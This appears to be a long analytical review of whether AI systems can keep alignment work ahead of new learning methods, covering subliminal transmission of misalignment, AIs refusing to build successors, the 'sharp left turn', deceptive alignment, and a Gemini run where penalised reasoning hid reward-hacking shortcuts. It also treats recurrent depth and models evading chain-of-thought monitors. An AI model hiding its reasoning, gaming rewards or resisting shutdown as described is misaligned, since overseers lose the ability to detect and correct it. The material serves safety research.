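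In a more recent criticism of the correction process, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) expects developers to fix the visible problems quickly and then run out of evidence about the rest. Gillen compares them to someone who has to build a cargo ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of use, but can test it only on a lake. Leaks and poor handling show up on the lake and are easy to fix. To prepare for the storm, the builder has to work out how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthen the ship accordingly.

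An AI faces the equivalent of the storm once it has helped to run many large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought carefully about its own aims. Gillen gives human examples of what might then change. A person can have a desire that never affects their behaviour because they see no way to satisfy it, or follow a habit they would drop if they examined it. Neither would necessarily show up beforehand in what the person says or thinks. A corrigible AI might want to warn its developers about such a fault, but it can't report a desire it hasn't discovered, so it would be guessing about its own future much as they are.

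Current training makes this worse, because developers can remove a bad behaviour by training against examples of it without knowing whether they have removed the cause. This matters in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI might develop. Developers read an AI's written reasoning and change its training until its successor appears to have the right principles. They then trust that successor to check a third system, whose reasoning they can't read. If the training has only taught the successor to write acceptable reasoning, the developers have lost their evidence about both it and the third system.

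In the formula above, c is zero for an error that nobody can detect. Suppose each step adds one unit of error, 5% of which is undetectable, and each system corrects half of the detectable error it inherits. After 100 steps, the detectable error is below 1.9 units, but the undetectable error has reached five units.

Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail. Gillen bases this estimate on imagining faults that would pass every available test and judging how plausible each one is, and acknowledges that such a search can exaggerate the risk by turning up far-fetched examples. Better tools for reading networks could also reveal more faults. Still, at least one prominent supporter of the basin argument, Max Harms, has accepted the criticism. Harms had proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, but now expects the cycle of noticing and fixing flaws to stop working long before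 a system is robustly corrigible, unless researchers gain more theoretical understanding.

### Traits that pass through training data

Systems can also pass on traits that neither they nor their developers intend to. Developers often train one language model on text that another has written, a practice called distillation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a list of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

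Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher model misaligned by training it to write insecure code, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated. Students trained on the filtered lists still gave misaligned answers much more often than the students of ordinary teachers. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or solutions to math problems instead of number lists. Neither people nor AI classifiers could reliably detect the trait in the data.

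The effect largely depended on the teacher and student having started as the same model, and the mathematics shows why. Let both start from the same weights, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ. If J is the table of slopes that relates each output to each weight, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jδ. Gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

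δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which can't be negative. The student's first small step therefore takes it towards the teacher or nowhere, whatever the training data is about. If the two models start from different weights, a small δ no longer describes the difference between them and the derivation doesn't apply. In one demonstration, a student network learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating its teacher's responses to random noise, using only outputs that had nothing to do with digits.

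*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that subliminal learning in language models came mainly from rare points in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Excluding those points from training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Developers therefore have some ways to reduce this kind of inheritance, though excluding the right points requires knowing which preferences to compare.

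These results matter most for a chain of closely related models. A hidden fault could pass from one model to the next through data that looks harmless, and a predecessor with the same fault would be poorly suited to inspecting that data. An aligned predecessor might pass on good traits in the same way. A successor built with a new kind of network would probably inherit neither faults nor good traits through hidden patterns in the data, so developers would have to instil alignment in other ways.

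### Systems that refuse to build successors

A system might build a misaligned successor, but it might also refuse to build any successor. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI threatens its AI creator for the same reasons that it threatens people. The creator therefore has to work out how to build a more capable system that is aligned with it, which elifland and niplav call the successor alignment problem in *Successor alignment*. Solving this problem may take much the same skills as aligning the successor with people, but the successor would serve its AI creator instead.

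Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The new system starts dismantling the computers its maker runs on and resists being stopped. Giving both the same goal may not help. If each gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the second is a stronger competitor. The first could have both pursue a shared score, but its training may have given it aims that differ from that score. It might value collecting steel for its own sake, while its successor discovers that aluminium paperclips score better. To pass on its real aims, the first AI would have to find out what they are, which means solving the same problem of interpreting a neural network that human researchers face.

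How an AI responds to this depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning the improved system. Salib considered recognising the risk the easiest and alignment the hardest, because most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, few can improve the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that AI progress would pause at around human level if AIs could decide, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first. He argued that if AIs gain the abilities in a different order, alignment is usually easy enough for people to benefit too. One exception is a narrow system that is very good at improving AI but unaware that it has goals to protect.

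Competition might push AIs to improve themselves even if each would rather not. Salib thinks they could resist this pressure better than people can, because they might show one another their code, and exact copies could predict one another's choices.

Several commenters replied that an AI has many safer ways to become more capable. It could move to faster processors, add a search engine, or make copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but expected them to be less transformative. Another commenter suggested that an AI could improve in small steps and restore a backup if its values changed. Salib answered that the changed version would want to keep its new values, so it might not agree to restore the backup.

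Aligning a successor may be easier for machines than for people. *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests that human values may be unusually narrow, so that a future with almost everything people care about could still be terrible if one thing were missing. A machine might accept a wider range of outcomes, just as it can work over a wider range of temperatures. It could then be satisfied with a successor that shared its values only roughly, whereas an equally rough match to human values would be disastrous for people.

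An AI's reluctance may also matter little while people remain in charge of training. If one system refuses to work on its successor, a developer can retrain it or use another. Christiano doesn't seem to be counting on a pause, since he told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

Some refusals would help operators who delegate alignment work, because the system would be warning them about a successor it couldn't align. But a misaligned system would also have reason to give that warning about a successor that threatened it, so operators couldn't treat the warning as proof of good motives and would have to check whether the method was dangerous. Even if they heeded a correct warning, a rival could still use the method.

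## Methods that come into use before they can be aligned

An aligned system may be able to adapt alignment to a new learning method but finish too late. A method's adaptation lag is the time between its first powerful use and its first aligned, competitive version. The fourth premise of the delegation argument requires this lag to be short. The lag depends on how good the researchers are and on when they learn about the method.

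Suppose alignment researchers, whether people or AI systems, learn how a method works at time K. Someone first puts it to powerful use at time U, and the researchers need a further time a to adapt it. The lag is then

K + a − U,

or zero if this is negative.

If people discover a method before any aligned AI is good enough to help adapt it, human researchers have to adapt it themselves, which may take a long time. But they may have some warning, because people often publish an idea well before anyone builds a powerful system with it. If adaptation starts at publication and takes 24 months, and the first powerful use comes 18 months after publication, the aligned version will be ready six months after that first use.

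An aligned AI that discovers a training method knows about it before anyone else and may develop an aligned version faster. But if that takes the AI six months and its developer starts using the method immediately, the method is still in use for six months before the aligned version is ready. The AI can warn the developer, but an AI that is aligned in Christiano's narrow sense tries to do what its operators want, so alignment alone doesn't prevent them from using the method despite the warning.

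The longest delays are likely when a rival discovers the method. If the rival uses it secretly for ten months, researchers elsewhere can't start adapting to it until those months have passed. If the adaptation then takes six months, the total lag is 16 months.

A lag does more harm the faster the method pays off. If users of the new method gain resources at a continuous rate r and everyone else at a lower rate s, the ratio between the two groups' resources shifts by a factor of e^((r−s)T) over a lag of length T. If the group without the method starts with 99% of all resources, it loses its majority when (r − s)T reaches ln 99, or about 4.6. In the earlier example, where a rival doubles its resources every year while the others grow theirs by half, that took about sixteen years, so a two-year lag would leave the majority with 98%. If the same growth happened every month, the majority would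 be lost after about sixteen months, eight months before a two-year lag ended.

### When rivals use components that fit no alignment scheme

Wei Dai asked Christiano what an aligned AI would do if other AIs made themselves more capable with new algorithmic components that didn't fit its alignment scheme. The AI could do without the components and fall behind, adopt them and risk its alignment, or look for a way to align them while its rivals pulled ahead. Dai saw this as one of several urgent problems that AI systems will face, and thought people were unlikely to predict and solve them all beforehand.

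Dai also expected rivals to exploit the delay. Almost any AI, aligned or not, has reason to support a ban on a technology that could destroy everything, but a method that only aligned AIs struggle to use gives unaligned AIs an advantage. If aligned AIs have to wait for slow human decisions about how to improve themselves safely, he argued, unaligned AIs will refuse to wait and move ahead as fast as they can.

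Another participant replied that unaligned AIs might have the same problem, since their aims could be just as complicated and hard to preserve. Salib's argument that an AI would hesitate to build a more capable successor supports this. But this is not very reassuring if the rival is a company run by people, or an AI that doesn't know it has aims to protect.

Christiano's main reply was that problems like this wouldn't greatly reduce the value of aligning present methods. He gave a rough model. Let P₁ be the probability that people learn to coordinate well before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic if unaligned. Let P₂ be the probability that they do so before the next serious hurdle after that. If there are no later hurdles, solving alignment is worth 1 − P₁, the chance that people will need the solution. If a later hurdle would be fatal without coordination, it is worth only P₂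 − P₁. Christiano argued that

P₂ − P₁ ≥ ½(1 − P₁).

If people haven't learned to coordinate by the time AI arrives, they therefore have at least an even chance of learning to before the next hurdle. With P₁ = 0.2 and P₂ = 0.6, for example, the value of solving alignment falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

Dai thought an even chance was much too optimistic. He read Christiano as arguing only that AI could help people coordinate as much as it helped them create dangerous technology. The estimate is especially doubtful for new learning methods, because AI systems that are good at inventing them could leave very little time before the next hurdle. In his reply, Christiano also defends work on present methods by relying on people to coordinate in time, without showing that aligned AI would adapt to a rival's method in time.

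### If capabilities jump and alignment does not

Even a lag of a few weeks could be too long if a system's abilities rose abruptly. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, predicted that some AI would begin to work well far outside the situations it was trained on. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without having evolved to build rockets. Soares expected that the AI's alignment would not carry over to these new situations. He called this change a "sharp left turn", and it doesn't require the AI to improve itself.

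His explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies them all. A system that learns enough of these lessons tends to keep getting better at everything. But this logic does not determine what the system uses its abilities for, so nothing similar pulls its goals towards those of its developers. Better reasoning may even undermine good habits, since a system that has learned to accept being switched off may work out that it can achieve more of almost any goal if it stays on.

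Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, rewards them for not stripping the landscape of resources, and finds that they answer moral questions well, so it concludes that alignment is easy. When one of the systems takes a "sharp left turn", Soares's term for the point at which capabilities begin to generalize far beyond training, its accurate thinking carries over to the outside world but its willingness to be removed does not.

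The main evidence is human evolution, which optimised people for reproductive fitness without making it their aim. People evolved hunger and sexual desire instead, and when they became intelligent enough to understand fitness, they invented contraception. Meanwhile, their abilities rose steeply compared with those of other animals on measures such as flight speed.

Evolution is only one example, and AI training differs from it in ways that developers can use. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that any successful alignment plan will use such a difference, so we can't tell from this example alone which plans will fail. The commenter also suggested that AI could become superhuman at science long before it pursued goals coherently enough to resist its developers. That interval would be very useful for adapting alignment to new methods. The commenter compared this to how people learned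 to harness enormous amounts of energy without being able to create noticeable amounts of matter, even though matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise AI and how much they let it do independently. If so, delegating work to AI makes the pessimistic case more relevant over time, because people supervise a smaller share of the work with each generation.

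Soares named some things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence. He said in advance that good performance on moral questions would not change it, because he expected systems to improve on such measures before the turn. His position is consistent, but it means that several years of well-behaved models can't do much to settle the argument.

### Whether gradual progress gives enough time

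In a reply to Hubinger's 2025 essay, one researcher argued that AI progress had been extremely smooth and that each aligned model could help align a slightly more capable one. The new model is also less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so developers can give it good values early and try to preserve them.

Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. But he thought progress was smooth in the way exponential growth is, with the gap between successive models always growing. Another researcher replied that whether the gap grows depends on the unit. If the longest task that models can usually complete takes a person one, two, four and then eight hours in successive generations, the difference between generations grows from one hour to four, but the ratio stays at two. Scores based on how often one model beats another, or on results across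 many benchmarks, had risen roughly in a straight line.

Nobody knows which unit best reflects how hard the next model will be to supervise. But neither unit measures a change of training method, which can require new alignment work even when scores barely rise.

The risk that most worried Hubinger involves this kind of change. In early 2024, he considered three ways training might produce dangerous goals. He gave a 5–10% chance that learning to predict text would by itself cause a catastrophic problem, an estimate he had lowered to 1–5% by late 2025. He gave a 10–15% chance that further training would bring out a malicious character the model had learned to imitate. He gave the highest chance, 20–25%, to dangerous goals arising from trial-and-error training on tasks that require a system to influence the world over a long time, such as running a company.

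Running a company profitably for years usually requires acquiring resources, gaining influence and staying in business, so training an AI system on tasks like this rewards it for seeking power. If the system also develops lasting goals of its own, it has a reason to act aligned until training ends, so that developers don't change those goals. Hubinger wrote that developers hadn't yet done much training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

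He made a similar point about the problems developers have solved. The misaligned behaviour they had found was easy to recognise, often because the model's intentions were written out in its reasoning. People could also still check most of a model's work directly. Success under these conditions is weak evidence of success with models that hide their aims better or do work people can't follow.

Hubinger supported using AI to work on the hard problems, but he argued against leaving everything to it. An automated researcher might take a while to find a solution, and a developer in a race might not have that long. Aligning the automated researcher might also require solving some of the hard problems first. People who start now can build small models with the expected faults and practise detecting and repairing them, which shortens the later work.

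### What machines have invented so far

AI systems have already helped to invent parts of learning methods. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Google DeepMind researchers used a computer to find a rule for learning by trial and error instead of writing one themselves. Many agents played video games while a separate network determined how each agent updated its behaviour and predictions after each stretch of play. The researchers adjusted this network so that the agents trained with it would score higher. The resulting rule beat the existing human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on games that were not used to discover it.

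This rule replaces only the procedure that adjusts a model. People still choose the score, so techniques that improve the training signal should still apply. Researchers may find it harder to interpret what an agent has learned, because the rule makes agents learn some predictions whose meaning nobody specified. The study used games with clear scores, so it gives no direct evidence about how training a chatbot with the rule would affect its motives.

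AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced the same year, affected a major company's model training more directly. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The new program computes the same result as the old one, so every existing alignment technique still applied and the adaptation lag was zero.

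The Claude agents that repaired ten alignment failures in 2026 also devised training methods, but these were close enough to published techniques that researchers could test them with existing benchmarks and audits. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that AI was automating some parts of AI research while people remained involved.

Alignment researchers did not have to start over for any of these inventions. This is modest evidence for the delegation argument, since it shows that machine-made improvements can leave existing alignment techniques intact. But in each case people set up a narrow search with an automatic score, and such a search is unlikely to produce a surprising new kind of system. So far, a design that people invented and published has been a better test of how quickly alignment can adapt.

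### A safeguard that came with the method

That design changes how language models reason. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the early 2020s, researchers found that models solved harder problems when they first wrote out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Developers later trained models by trial and error to write long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI released its first such reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

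The new method had an unexpected safety benefit, because people or other AI systems could read the model's reasoning and look for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this works better for reasoning models than for earlier ones. When people asked an older model to think aloud, its steps were under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of its output, whereas a reasoning model uses the text as part of its calculation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and answers alone.

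The structure of the network makes it hard for a model to solve long problems without writing out intermediate steps. An ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, each performing one stage of the calculation. A later layer can't send its result back to an earlier one, except by influencing a written token that the model then reads. A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 successive stages of calculation without writing anything down, so a problem that needs thousands of stages requires it to write and read text many times.

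This limit doesn't guarantee that the text is honest or complete. Hubinger doubted that the text would reveal all sabotage of safety research, since an AI can ruin an experiment by reversing a plus or minus sign, which takes hardly any reasoning. Another researcher answered that ruling out all sabotage that needs long reasoning would still be a great help. Both points seem right, so written reasoning is a valuable check on complicated plans, though it is weak at catching simple acts.

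### When training changes the written reasoning

Developers can damage this safeguard without changing the network at all. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on its new model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying report. The figures come from a small run that was not part of any released model.

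A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

This could badly mislead a developer. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the signs of them. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, of which 112 went unmentioned, there would be 1,260 at the end, of which about 459 went unmentioned. The unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A developer who counted only the mentioned ones would see an apparent improvement of 10%, even though the behaviour had got worse. Someone who searched for telltale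 words would see a much larger apparent improvement.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which it had removed the penalty's access to the reasoning. In the second run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. OpenAI researchers had warned of this effect in March 2025, more than a year before Google's report, but Google still made the mistake. A safeguard that depends on everyone avoiding a known error therefore needs regular checks.

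Models may also learn to control their reasoning without any such accident. Before Astra, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control as reassuring, because a model that can't choose what its reasoning reveals will have trouble hiding a plan. But according to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at this than that result would suggest, and in October 2026 it was still better than every current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

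### Reasoning that is not in words

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model used a technique that improved its performance but made less of its thinking visible. The technique, recurrent depth, sends each token through the same group of layers several times before the model writes the next one. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes that the reported design resembles one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025.

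Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said he was extremely concerned, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026). He didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, and its use of the technique was reportedly limited. But he feared that OpenAI could later increase the number of repetitions enormously and make the written reasoning useless as a check.

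Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, was less alarmed. He argues that reusing layers adds unwritten calculation before each token, as building a larger model does, but doesn't suppress written reasoning. For example, in a 60-layer network that runs 20 of its layers four times, each token passes through 120 layers. An ordinary 120-layer network would have the same limit on unwritten reasoning, and people don't generally treat deeper networks as a new kind of danger.

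This argument depends on how the model stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, which language models keep so that they don't have to recalculate them. In an ordinary model, each layer reads only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, which preserves the limit. A model that repeats its layers can save memory by sharing one store among all the repetitions. The first pass over a new token can then read results from the fourth pass over the previous one, so each token can extend the chain of unwritten calculation by up to 60 layers, or about 60,000 layers over 1,000 tokens. The model would still have to write the tokens, but they could be meaningless filler.

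Outsiders therefore need to know which design a company has used. Redwood Research has asked AI companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much complex reasoning their models could do without writing it down. It suggests measuring "opaque serial depth", a Google DeepMind concept that roughly means the longest chain of successive hidden calculations a model can perform. Redwood's companion document sets out a specific way to calculate it. These are still proposals, and they were published after the technique had reached a leading model.

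OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, says that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. But the model broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of it hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and took this to mean that evasion may be possible mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

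So Astra may be better aligned than its predecessor, but developers are less able to confirm that the improvement in its behaviour is genuine. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. He has also written that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". If unwritten reasoning makes models cheaper or more capable, a developer that keeps reasoning readable will be at a disadvantage to rivals that do not.

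### Systems that keep learning

Written reasoning is also less informative if a model keeps learning while people use it. A conclusion it reaches on Monday could change its weights and affect what it does on Friday without appearing in Friday's reasoning. Tests run before its release would have measured an earlier version of the system.

A model can get some of the same effect by taking notes. In 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued to Christiano that future models would store information outside their weights, for instance in notes on the internet. Tools that look for a model's knowledge in its weights would then miss part of it. Christiano thought researchers could study such problems in models that weren't yet capable of causing a catastrophe. This is a good answer if developers introduce the new form of learning in weak systems first and give researchers time to study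 it, but it is less convincing if they add it to a model that is already very powerful.

### How long the adaptation has taken

Reasoning models give a rough idea of how long adaptation can take when people do most of the work. About six months after the release of o1, OpenAI researchers had shown that reading a model's reasoning could expose cheating and that penalising the reasoning could hide the cheating. In December 2025, fifteen months after the release, OpenAI published its first broad set of tests for how well people can monitor reasoning. The report that Astra used recurrent depth followed less than nine months later.

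More than two years after o1, adaptation to reasoning models is at best partial, and whether the adaptation lag has ended depends on how strictly one applies the definition. Existing alignment training carried over well enough for Hubinger to call most current models pretty well aligned, and developers released reasoning models that were useful and competitive. But researchers still can't reliably confirm that a model's reasoning reflects its aims, and the training method has changed while they were working on a way to do so.

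Researchers had unusually long notice of the latest change. Geiping and colleagues published their version of recurrent depth in February 2025, about nineteen months before the report on Astra, but researchers still had no agreed measure of unwritten reasoning when the report appeared. If an AI system invents the next such method and its developer uses it the same week, alignment researchers will have no advance notice.

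## Automated research that outpaces alignment work

AI systems may invent learning methods one after another, so alignment researchers could fall behind even if they deal with each method fairly quickly. The fourth premise requires aligned AI to do the alignment work in time, and whether it can depends on how much automation speeds up that work compared with the discovery of new methods.

### A growing backlog

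Suppose developers discover an important new method every 12 months, and an alignment team needs 6 months to produce an aligned version of it. The team finishes each version six months before the next method arrives. If automation then makes discovery ten times as fast and alignment four times as fast, new methods arrive every 1.2 months, but each takes 1.5 months to align. Each year, ten methods arrive and the team aligns eight, so the backlog grows by two.

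More generally, let D be the time between discoveries and A the time the team needs to align one method, both before automation. If automation speeds up discovery by a factor d and alignment by a factor a, the team keeps up when

A/a ≤ D/d, or equivalently a/d ≥ A/D.

Here A/D is one half, so alignment has to speed up at least half as much as discovery. The table shows how the backlog changes with the two speed-ups.

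| Discovery speed-up | Alignment speed-up | New methods per year | Methods the team can align per year | Backlog after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | None |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Alignment can speed up less than discovery and still keep pace, but only because the team started with time to spare. If the team had needed the full 12 months for each method, even a slightly smaller speed-up for alignment than for discovery would have produced a backlog.

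A growing backlog can look like progress at first, because delays are still shorter than they were before automation. The first method after automation gets its aligned version in 1.5 months instead of 6. The delay grows by 0.3 months with each later method, so it returns to 6 months only with the sixteenth, a year and a half later. But developers now find five new methods in 6 months, which used to be half the time between discoveries.

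Discoveries also come at irregular intervals, so the break-even point is too optimistic. If they arrive at random and the team is busy for a fraction u of the time, a standard result in queueing theory says that the average wait before work on a method begins is u/(2(1 − u)) times the time needed to align it. Before automation, u is one half and the wait is 3 months. If discovery then speeds up tenfold and alignment 5.5-fold, the team is busy 91% of the time. New methods then wait about 5.5 months, although aligning each one takes only 1.1 months. The team needs substantial spare capacity to start on new methods promptly.

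### Extra teams and shared techniques

A second alignment team would raise capacity from eight methods a year to sixteen and clear the backlog. But if one method builds on another, the second team may have to wait for the first to finish. Extra teams also don't shorten the 1.5 months each method takes.

Shared techniques shorten the time each method takes. If a fifth of the work on each method carries over from earlier ones, that time falls to 1.2 months and the backlog stops growing. With a good recipe for a whole research programme, much more of the work would carry over.

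Interactions between methods have the opposite effect. Suppose each earlier method adds 2% to the work of aligning the next, because researchers have to check the two in combination. Even if automation speeds up discovery and alignment equally, the work on each method will have doubled after 50 methods, and the team will have no time to spare. That takes fifty years at one method a year, but only five at ten a year. Automation can therefore cause a backlog without favouring capabilities, because it gives people years instead of decades to prepare.

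### How much research AI already does

The model's speed-ups are invented, but companies have begun to measure how far AI has taken over their research. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, defines AI research automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which AI builds its successors without any human intervention. AISI says that AI agents now write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. An OpenAI employee similarly told Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments that people direct.

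Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This figure measures the quantity of code, but not how much each piece mattered or how long people took to check it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a broader measure. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated how automated it was,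 from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

Anthropic calls these measurements prototypes and plans to have outside evaluators verify them. For now, it uses its own model to judge how much its model does, which is a good reason for caution about the exact figure. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that moderate rating errors wouldn't change the overall trend.

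The share's implications for the pace of research are harder to determine. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers the fraction of work done by AI to be a nearly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. A company might have AI agents run thousands of minor experiments that it would never have paid people to run. This would raise the AI share a lot but might speed up research only slightly. The share can also understate the speedup. If AI did 26% of the old work instantly and left everything else unchanged, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speedup could be larger, because AI can also speed up the tasks on which it only collaborates.

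### How much faster capabilities are improving

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

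This estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

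Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A faster pace on these doesn't imply a faster pace on the fuzzy tasks that make up much of alignment research.

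Outsiders can't fully check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The finding still surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This may be partly because outsiders mostly see released models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The data on internal models make that conclusion much harder to defend.

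Measurement can also lag behind events. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

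In the backlog model, doubling the rate of discovery uses up all the alignment team's spare time but doesn't create a backlog. The comparison with METR's results is loose, because METR measured improvement in benchmark scores rather than the arrival of new methods, and many improvements need no new alignment work. Still, it suggests that the model's tenfold speed-up is well beyond anything METR has observed.

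### When computing power is limited

AI may be making researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much AI must be speeding up researchers' labour for capabilities to improve at twice the old rate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates progress from training compute and progress from better algorithms. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the two growth rates add together. If each contributed half of the old rate of progress and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3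 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to

√(L × C),

where L is labour and C is experimental compute. With C fixed, labour must speed up by the square of the desired gain, or 4 to 9 times.

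The last step accounts for researchers finding the easiest improvements first. Faster progress uses these up sooner, so labour has to keep accelerating to maintain the new pace. Cotra's best guess is that the labour speed-up reaches a factor of about 10 after several months of this. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12x, which fits well with Cotra's estimate. But this agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain and such surveys may be unreliable. METR warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to them.

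The square-root rule lets unlimited labour make up for limited compute. But beyond some point, experiments might need so much compute that extra labour no longer helps. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this possibility as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. O'Shei's *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026) makes a similar argument about METR's findings. A faster team can write and debug its tests in hours instead of days, but it still has to wait for time on a cluster, so the bottleneck shifts to hardware and verification.

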